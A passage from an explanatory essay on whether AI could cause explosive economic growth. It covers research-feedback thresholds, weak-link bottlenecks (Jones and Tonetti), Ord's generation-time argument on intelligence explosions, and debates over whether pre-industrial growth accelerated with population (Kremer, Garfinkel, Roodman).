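The last row assumes that capital earns a third of income, which makes e about 1.5f. General research adds little to the sum because its β is high. In the first row, automating all software research only brings the sum to 1, where growth is exponential.

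At these surprisingly low thresholds, people could still be doing more than four-fifths of the tasks, and their number would not have to grow. This is because, in the formula, research effort can rise without limit as machine labour increases, even if human labour stays the same. Davidson and colleagues also study bottlenecks and find that explosive growth is still possible if automation advances fast enough.

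Most of the effect comes from hardware. Hardware's β of 0.2 means that a permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes hardware 32 times as efficient, which reflects the unusually rapid historical progress of computer chips. If hardware had a β of 1, machines would have to do 50 percent, rather than 17 percent, of the tasks in software and hardware research to reach the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which machines do all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25 and the wider economy about 0.07, for a total of 1.32. Software research alone would be at the threshold of 1, so even a little automation elsewhere makes growth explosive.

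This case depends heavily on the β for software. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, software would contribute 0.67 and the total would be 0.99, just too low for explosive growth. The timing depends on how quickly better chips come into use. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use improved software for research almost immediately, while improved hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

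## The view that AI researchers would add much less than their number suggests

A million copies of a program that analyses data would add little to biology if people still had to run every experiment by hand. Several economists argue that AI researchers will raise growth only slowly, because research and production both include tasks that machines do badly or not at all. The philosopher Toby Ord argues separately that AI researchers, however many there are, need time to build their successors, and that the equations for a software loop leave out this time.

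### One unlimited task

Suppose a research project consists of analysis and experiments, and each accounts for half of the cost. Let X be the amount of analysis and Z the amount of experimental work, both starting at 1. Economists often combine such tasks with the formula

output = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows. Once analysis is unlimited, only the term for experiments remains, and output cannot rise further without more experiments. In the table, Z stays at 1.

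| Amount of analysis | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited analysis raises research effort by 35 percent, and most of that increase comes from the first doubling of analysis. If λ = 1 in the idea production function, technology would at first grow 35 percent faster. With β = 3, its level would eventually be about 10 percent higher.

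Economists call such tasks weak links. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, too brittle to work. Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seal in 1993, the same year he published his model of population and technology. Aghion, Jones and Jones later applied the idea to AI.

### What unlimited software would be worth

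Someone with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation in statistics. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

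The two-task formula also gives the value of making any group of tasks unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the country "just 2% richer", as Jones put it in slides for a May 2026 talk. The gain is smaller at lower values of σ.

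| Share of costs made unlimited | Gain, σ = 0.2 | Gain, σ = 0.3 | Gain, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| One-third | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| One-half | 19% | 35% | 100% |

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports an example from the essay. If cognitive labour made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it, GDP would rise by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

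These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers do nothing else. If half of all inputs moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the inputs already in use, the output of those tasks would double. GDP would then rise by 138 percent instead of 19. An accountant who becomes an electrician may be less productive than existing electricians, so the true gain would probably lie between these figures. The calculation also leaves out any new ideas that the software might produce.

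Jones also argues from history that AI might not speed growth up. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all spread through the whole economy, and many such inventions automated part of the work of research. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Growth might have slowed without them, in which case AI might be the next invention needed to keep it at 2 percent. Jones still considers it quite possible that AI will speed growth up.

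He does not think slow gains would make AI safe. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve first, but breaking a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is very good at software engineering to attack the financial system long before AI has made the economy much richer.

### How much past growth came from automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines how weak links have affected growth so far. This required knowing when machines took over each kind of work, but no such record existed. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes reports.

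They first asked the chatbot to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry. Each task had to be something people could do in principle and had to have existed throughout the period. For car manufacturing, their examples included engine assembly and windshield installation. They then asked the chatbot to estimate the fraction of each task done by machines on dates roughly ten years apart, and averaged the answers.

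For US private business, the average rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

In the model, people and machines are interchangeable within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than a person would.

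Jones and Tonetti calculated in two steps how much faster machines improved than people. When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, and output per worker rises. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1−σ), or about 2.4 percentage points, to annual growth in labour's productivity. Measured growth was 2.3 points, which leaves almost nothing to be explained by people getting better at individual tasks or by any other source. Improving machines must then account for nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP. About 35 percent of income went to machines, so they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

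Next, Jones and Tonetti imagined that machines had kept improving at this pace but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The tasks already done by machines would have become extremely cheap, and machines' share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing instead of 42 percent. Further improvement would then have hardly mattered, and at least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

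This figure falls to 57 percent if the elasticity σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. The figure is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the estimated loss nearly vanishes. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times to check whether the answers agree.

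The evidence that σ is below 1 is stronger. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper. The share did rise from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Studies of how easily machines in general replace labour also tend to find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so σ for a fixed set of tasks should be lower still. But they describe the production of goods and services, and the tasks within research might be easier or harder to substitute.

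### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future from 2020. In the simulation, better technology makes machines more productive, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, and the parameters are set to λ = 1 and β = 3.

In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have in US private business. In the other, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has. The table gives the results from the March 2026 version.

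| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Level of income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |

Income becomes infinite in the second simulation only if people don't have to do a fixed share of the tasks. If they must always do 3 percent, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Growth in this simulation is already 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so it describes an economy that had automated quickly from the start. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040.

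Even the slow simulation does not stay slow forever. The feedback from ideas to output and back to research has a strength, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. Below 1, growth settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, that is 19 percent a year, though the economy would take a very long time to get there. At a Φ of 0.90 it would be only 9 percent.

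The simulations' long-run results are therefore sensitive to their assumptions. Slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in January 2026 used a σ of 0.5 and had a Φ of 1.40, so growth exploded even with private-business automation. The projections for the next few decades differed much less, with income in 2060 at 19 percent above the old trend in the January version and 13 percent above it in the March version.

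### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Weak links limit growth only until they improve, and Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The formula x/(1−σ) shows how such a race could go. If machines have become abundant and their share of income is stable, human labor limits output, and output per worker grows as people concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0, where tasks must be done in fixed proportions, halving the number of human tasks lets people do twice as much of each remaining one, so output doubles.

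| Share of remaining human tasks taken over each year | Years until half remain | Growth in output per worker, σ = 0 | Growth in output per worker, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 14 | 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 7 | 10% | 14% |
| 21% | 3.3 | 21% | 30% |

For the economy to grow 30 percent a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, machines would have to take over remaining tasks about 12 times as fast as they have since 1950, even though these are the tasks that have resisted automation longest. If automation stopped with 5 percent of tasks left, even unlimited output of the other 95 percent would make the economy only 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3.

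Much of the disagreement is therefore about x. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. The blogger expects robots to be capable of general labour around the end of the decade and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy, and σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

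The blogger's argument assumes that recent AI progress in cognitive work will extend to physical work. The historical data cannot test this assumption because they end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether recent AI systems have broken the trend.

### Objections to the calibration

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical accounting as reasonable but doubts that it can predict the effects of AI. He was responding to the January 2026 version of the model, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040. Most of his objections also apply to the March version, which has the same structure.

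One objection is that the model assumes a new idea improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In reality, companies have a strong reason to work on the scarcest tasks, because those earn the highest returns. These bottlenecks would then ease faster than the model allows.

Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research speeding up AI research. The model also automates research and production together, so it cannot reproduce Davidson and colleagues' simulation, in which machines take over software research long before they take over other work.

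Their calibration also treats λ and φ as constants. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and λ by helping them choose more promising experiments. He also wants a model to include digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI, so that the slow growth of the human workforce would matter less. Finally, people and machines may work on a task together, and better machines could then make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks before anybody automates them.

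Coey has not built a model with these features, and he acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model". His objections make slow growth less certain but do not provide an alternative forecast. His objection about AI research matters most here because AI developers would have the strongest incentive and the best opportunity to automate their own work first.

### Rounds of improvement

Even if AI could do every research task, developers would still have to design, train and deploy each new system before it could help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the generation time. The usual equations for the software loop have no generation time, because in them every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next.

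The difference can be large. Take the software loop with λ = 1, β = 0.8 and initial growth of 50 percent a year:

dA/dt = 0.5 × A^1.2

In a stepwise version with rounds of one year, each round adds 0.5 × A^1.2 to the current level. Both versions start at 1.

| Year | Software efficiency, continuous | Software efficiency, one-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 13 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 98 | 19 |
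| 8 | 3,125 | 72 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 157 |
| 10 | Infinite | 372 |
| 15 | – | 219,000 |

The stepwise version also grows faster than exponentially. Its growth rate rises from 50 percent in the first year to 137 percent in the tenth and over 400 percent in the fifteenth. But it never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds whatever rule sets the size of the improvements, as long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

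Infinity becomes possible again if rounds keep getting shorter. If each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first. Ord proves that a stepwise process reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Generation times can keep falling and still have no finite total. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, though a million rounds take only about 14 years. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, about 100 years.

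Ord uses these two sequences to show that neither condition can make up for the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the process never reaches infinity, even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the process does reach infinity, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. But whether a process reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows beforehand. Starting from A = 1, the first process is at 2,048 after three rounds, which take less than two years, while the second is still below 3.

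Continuous equations do not always reach infinity in finite time either. If growth follows dA/dt = A log A, doubling times keep shrinking, but A remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Starting from 2.7, A would be 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and about 500 million after three.

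### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon stop if the underlying model stayed the same. Better pretraining, the first stage of training a model, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

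He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI does more of the research and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Rounds reach their minimum length | Exponential, at a machine pace |
| 3 | Improvements become harder to find | Slows and levels off |

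Until the last phase, each round is assumed to improve the system by about the same percentage. If each round improved it by 50 percent, shortening the rounds from a year to a month would raise growth from 50 percent a year to about 130-fold a year. Growth in Phase 2 could therefore be extremely fast even though it had stopped accelerating.

The levelling off could come well before any ultimate limit to intelligence. AI developers might exhaust what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or lack the training data for some skills. Weak links could also limit how short a round can get, for example if every new system needs a physical experiment that takes months.

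### What this changes for forecasts

Accelerating growth does not by itself show that a quantity will become infinite by some date. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, a forecaster might fit a hyperbola and calculate when it reaches infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would remain finite at every later date.

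Current returns to research also can't establish whether an explosion will happen. Eth and Davidson's condition for one, that r must be above 1, is exact only if the relationship between research and technological progress keeps the same form as technology advances. Ord regards a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because returns could fall later, and an r below 1 as limited evidence against one. He suggests tracking generation times too, and says governments could require the leading AI companies to report them.

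The choice of measure can also mislead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a person would need. That length could in principle become infinite just because a system had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked other abilities, such as continuing to learn while it works.

Ord's result changes forecasts of the next few years much less. If each round took one month instead of one year, the stepwise curve in the worked example would be only about 10 percent below the continuous one after four years. Ord also doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally.

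A large speed-up would not require accelerating growth. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast without otherwise changing its course, each year would bring what would have taken a decade. Ord considers that fast enough to be dangerous, because safety research and public debate might not speed up with it.

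## Whether growth really rose with world population before industry

Forecasts that AI will speed up growth rely on the claim that growth accelerated for thousands of years because more people had more ideas. Others argue that growth jumped once or twice, with farming and with industry, and was otherwise roughly steady. Both sides agree that the world economy grows much faster now than it did in 1500, but they disagree about the millennia before then, for which the evidence is poor.

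### Kremer's regressions

Kremer split the million years before 1990 into 37 periods, the longest lasting 700,000 years and the shortest ten. He compared the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate during that period, and fitted a straight line. He then repeated this with other samples, other historians' figures and single regions.

| Data | Periods | Extra growth per billion people (points a year) | Share of variation explained |
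|---|---|---|---|
| World, all periods | 37 | 0.52 | 92% |
| World, from 200 BC | 27 | 0.54 | 91% |
| World, weighted by length of period | 37 | 0.50 | 62% |
| World, from 200 BC, weighted | 27 | 0.55 | 79% |
| World, periods of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 | 85% |
| World, Deevey's figures | 10 | 0.52 | 98% |
| World, Clark's figures | 18 | 0.50 | 82% |
| World, Durand's figures | 5 | 0.82 | 98% |
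| Europe, from 200 BC | 22 | 1.55 | 55% |
| China, from 200 BC | 22 | 1.21 | 30% |
| India, from 200 BC | 22 | 4.08 | 78% |

The slope is clearly positive in every row. It would be zero if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population. In most of the tests on the main world series, the line also passes close to zero growth at zero population, as it should if growth is proportional to population.

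Longer periods get more weight because a growth rate averaged over 275,000 years should contain much less random variation than one averaged over a decade. The slope is higher with 200-year periods because, in the model, growth speeds up within each period. The regional slopes are steeper partly because each region has only some of the world's people.

Kremer also checked whether the pattern appears only after industrialisation. In the weighted version, population significantly predicts growth at every date after 4000 BC. In the unweighted version, the link disappears for a time after the Roman Empire begins to decline, again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and between 1600 and 1650. The link is significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before the industrial revolution affected their populations.

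Kremer argues that random errors in the population data work against his finding. Suppose a population actually grows from 100 million to 110 million. If a historian puts the first figure at 90 million, growth appears to be 22 percent instead of 10, and if the historian puts it at 110 million, growth appears to be zero. Low estimates therefore tend to come with high measured growth, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

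He worries more about systematic errors. A historian who believed that growth had accelerated could fill the gaps with an accelerating curve. But Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the figures, seem to have thought that population rises after a great invention and then levels off.

### How little the early figures affect the fit

Edward Deevey's series puts world population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million and McEvedy and Jones's puts it at 7 million, but the two give almost identical slopes of growth against population, 0.522 and 0.524. Ancient growth was a tiny fraction of a percent a year on any estimate, so the early points sit close to the origin and the modern points determine the slope.

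Kremer counts this as a strength, because even a large proportional error in a tiny growth rate is a small absolute error. But it means the line can be far off proportionally for early history. If population had started at 5 million in 5000 BC and grown by 0.52 percent a year per billion people, it would have reached only 6 million by 1700, compared with Kremer's own figure of 610 million. Random shocks could explain part of the difference, since in this model a chance rise in population speeds up all later growth. The more natural reading is that growth rose less than in proportion to population.

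Averaging his figures over long periods makes the pattern easier to see:

| Period | Population, start to end (millions) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 0.071% |
| AD 1–1700 | 170 to 610 | 0.075% |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% |

Population growth hardly changed for nearly 7,000 years, although population rose more than a hundredfold. Kremer instead splits the history at AD 1 and finds growth of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073 percent from then until 1600. He cites the doubling as evidence of acceleration before industry, but most of the difference comes from slow growth before 5000 BC.

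### Where the ancient figures come from

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all trace back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's article.

For the period after 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) could draw on other writers' regional estimates, some of which rest on Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier periods, McEvedy and Jones had only archaeology and anthropology. The economist David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), quotes their assurance that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, concludes that for most countries their figures before 1500 are little more than guesses.

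Other population series are a weaker check than their number suggests. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that compilers usually make small changes to earlier estimates, which were themselves adapted from still earlier ones. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben said he collated published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". John Durand graded Colin Clark's estimates from A to D and gave most a D, meaning Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of finding evidence for one. Kremer used both Clark's and Durand's estimates as checks on his main series.

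HYDE, a newer database that climate researchers use, has the same problem. According to Newberry, it is essentially McEvedy and Jones with better figures for recent decades and some regional additions. Its compilers do publish error ranges, which Roodman reports in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The ranges are 5 percent either way for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

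These origins weaken the argument about random error, because extending a smooth curve into the past produces errors that are related to one another and to the shape of the curve. These errors could favour either side.

### The case for a single transition

Garfinkel fitted a more flexible equation to the same population figures:

(dN/dt)/N = aN^b

If b is 0, growth is exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate is proportional to population, as in the simple version of Kremer's model. Using data up to 1700, Garfinkel found that b lay roughly between −0.2 and 0.5. When he started with data from 10,000 BC and added later points one at a time, he could not distinguish b from zero until the data reached about 1750. Giving long periods more weight did make b significantly positive, but mainly because of the single period from 10,000 to 5000 BC.

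Once the data include the industrial revolution, b is positive under almost any explanation of what happened. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that does not grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2 percent a year. The regression would show growth rising with population, even though the growth rate jumped only once and population need not have caused the jump.

He leans towards such a jump, which he calls a phase transition, partly because most prominent economic historians favour one. In Robert Allen's version, expanding trade raised English wages. Expensive labour and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and those machines led to organised research. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed this limit on energy, which more inventors could not easily have done.

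The location of the industrial revolution is another difficulty for a theory based on population size. China had about 30 times Britain's population and comparable technology, yet Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions.

China's population history looks more like a series of surges and collapses than a smooth acceleration. In the figures Kremer uses, the population rose from 50 million in 800 to 115 million in 1200, fell to 81 million by 1400, and reached 160 million in 1600 and 330 million in 1800. Garfinkel attributes much of the last surge to potatoes and maize from the Americas, which grow on land poorly suited to rice or wheat. By one estimate, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, so the extra people don't seem to have brought much new technology.

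### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

In the comments below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the ancient data are unreliable but argued that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. He would then fall back on whichever theory was more plausible beforehand, which he thinks is continuous but noisy acceleration.

Christiano's main reason is that the usual rival, Hanson's sequence of growth modes, has more parameters, since it needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change. The extra parameters should make it fit better, so a slightly better fit is only weak evidence for it. He also thinks that steady growth within eras fits the data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition could take a few centuries and would look like acceleration while it lasted. The American crops also arrived at the start of this period.

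Random noise could also explain surges and plateaus in growth. Christiano saw both when he fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks. On that view, China might have industrialised a few centuries after Britain, a delay no larger than the noise in the model. Garfinkel doubts this, because historians see few signs that innovation in China was picking up.

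In a comment on the post, Roodman objected to using b = 1 as the hypothesis to reject. Growth accelerates and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date for any b above zero, so rejecting b = 1 refutes the simple version of Kremer's model but does not rule out slower acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that b above zero was the more important hypothesis. His interval for b in the data up to 1700 includes zero, but it also includes values that imply substantial acceleration.

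Roodman also asked for an explicit account of the errors, meaning the gaps between the curve and the data. If these gaps can take any form, any curve fits any data, so a test has to specify how random events affect growth. He tried to do this in his own model.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman models world product. In simplified form his equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + dY + random shocks

Here Y is output, s measures how productively the world reinvests it, and the constant d, which he estimates to be slightly negative, represents depreciation. B plays the same role as b. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes Y and therefore all later growth. A plague that lowers output, for example, also delays the inventions that output would have funded.

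His preferred estimate of B, from data between 10,000 BC and 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, whereas at B = 1 it would double the growth rate.

Ancient output is not known as precisely as the small standard error might suggest. Roodman estimated output by multiplying the disputed population figures by income per person, which he set at a subsistence level of $400 a year for 10,000 BC. For most dates before 1500, he assumed income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

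*Modeling the Human Trajectory* ran the model forward 10,000 times, starting in 10,000 BC. Among the first 20 runs, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one and was still finite in AD 5000 in others. In the median run, output became infinite in 1527. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

The fit is good partly because the model was fitted to the whole history. Roodman therefore also fitted it only to the data before each date and compared its prediction with what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. From 1960 on, growth was slower than the model predicted. If shocks were independent, as the model assumes, such long runs of high and then low values would be unlikely. The industrial revolution looks like a break, even allowing for a good deal of noise.

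In Roodman's 2020 projection, which started from 2019, world output reached infinity in 2047 in the median simulation, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. The smooth curve through his data would take world output from 74 trillion dollars in 2019 to 500 trillion in 2037, an average growth rate of about 11 percent a year, compared with less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

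The projection depends little on the ancient figures. When Roodman raised or lowered them in line with HYDE's error ranges, the date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The choice of measure matters more. When he used world population alone, whose growth had already slowed, he got a median date of 2175.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, attributes slow recent growth to higher output no longer leading to a larger population. A single equation for output cannot represent that change, because it has no separate term for population.

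Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero.

### When the loop accelerates

Garfinkel also argues that, with newer estimates of its parameters, Kremer's model may not predict acceleration at all. This objection does not depend on ancient figures.

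In that model, the growth rate of population scales as N^(λ − (1−α)β), where 1−α is land's share of output, so it rises with population only if

λ > (1−α)β

The table compares Kremer's own values with the β of 3.1 that economists have estimated for the modern United States.

| Values | λ | β | Land's share | Exponent on N | Growth rate when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 | doubles |
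| Modern β | 1 | 3.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 | falls by 2% |
| Modern β, low land share | 1 | 3.1 | 1/10 | 0.69 | rises by 61% |

In the second row, the condition just fails, and the growth rate stays almost constant even though people produce all the ideas. Flat growth between 5000 BC and 1700 would therefore show that the loop was too weak to speed up growth, not that population was irrelevant to technology. Something else, such as the spread of education or better rewards for inventors, would then have to explain the industrial revolution.

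The result reverses if land's share is slightly smaller. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth accelerates if the share is below 32 percent, and one-third is a high estimate, especially if capital grows with the economy. Roodman makes the same point with a model in which everything except natural resources can accumulate. If the resource share is one-tenth, output cannot settle at a constant level unless β is at least 10. His estimate of β for the modern United States is 4, with research measured by spending instead of people.

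Growth may accelerate only slowly even past the threshold. If every input except technology can expand in step with output, Roodman's equations imply that B approaches 1/(1 + β). A β of 4 gives a B of 0.2, so doubling output would raise the growth rate by only 15 percent. His historical estimate of B, 0.55, corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

Perhaps progress got harder only slowly for most of history and much faster in the past century. Or perhaps the loop was always weak, and other changes sped up growth and made it look stronger. A β estimated from modern laboratories may also be a poor guide to the work of farmers and blacksmiths. The AI loops depend on the β of present-day research, so a low β in ancient times would not be enough to make them accelerate.

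### Radiocarbon, genes and newer fits

Archaeologists also estimate a region's past population by counting radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and seeds from each century. More people leave more remains, so the counts give a rough idea of how many people lived there.

*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* estimates population in the central Mediterranean from 5,263 dates at 1,330 sites. The estimate is low until about 6100 BC, peaks around 5500 BC after farming arrives, and then declines for a thousand years. *Collapse and continuity* finds that population in the northern Fertile Crescent grew rapidly from about 2700 BC, levelled off within two centuries and fell steeply from about 2200 BC.

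Garfinkel saw the same shape in most of the regional graphs he examined, with growth concentrated in short bursts that authors often link to intensive farming. This fits a jump at the start of farming better than a smooth curve, but because the jumps came at different times in different places, together they could produce a gradual acceleration in the world total. *A model of long-term population growth*, however, describes periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, whether or not people farmed, with recessions and long plateaus in between.

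The method has some independent support. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which indicates the birth rate. Both measures showed faster growth after farming began and were significantly correlated. But remains decay, and what people leave behind changes with their way of life. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* questions how far radiocarbon methods can recover real growth rates.

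Genetic evidence has a different weakness. It yields estimates of effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises. This can happen when a growing group of farmers wipes out its neighbours, and studies of ancient DNA suggest that such replacements were common. Garfinkel had hoped to use growth rates estimated from genetic data as a rough guide but accepted this objection when a reader raised it.

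*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits new curves to a world population series that starts at 4.5 million in 10,000 BC. Growth is roughly exponential until 3000 BC, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then accelerates, and enters a still faster phase around 1693. This combines features of both accounts, but fitting a more elaborate curve doesn't make the early population figures more accurate.

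### What data would settle it

The most useful single number would be a reliable world population for AD 1. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 610 million in 1700, and that population followed a smooth curve in between. The exponent b then determines how many people there should have been in AD 1:

| Exponent b | Population in AD 1 (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 (exponential growth) | 294 |
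| 0.25 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 87 |
| 1 | 27 |

McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 170 million people in AD 1 implies a b of about 0.26. The midpoint of Durand's range, 300 million, implies no acceleration. An error of 75 percent either way around 170 million would allow any b from 0 to about 0.75. Some estimates put the population in 10,000 BC at 10 million, which would raise b to 0.45 if the AD 1 figure stayed at 170 million.

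Reducing the error in the population estimate for AD 1 to about 20 percent would rule out most of these values, if the estimate for 10,000 BC also improved. This would require independent regional estimates, with radiocarbon counts checked against censuses where these survive. Estimates for several dates between 5000 BC and AD 1500 would be better still, because a gradual acceleration and a jump at the start of farming can produce the same population in AD 1.

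Even exact population totals would show only whether growth accelerated, not whether extra people caused the acceleration, because population and technology rose together. Testing the cause requires comparing populations of different sizes that had no contact with one another.

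## Whether larger isolated societies developed more technology

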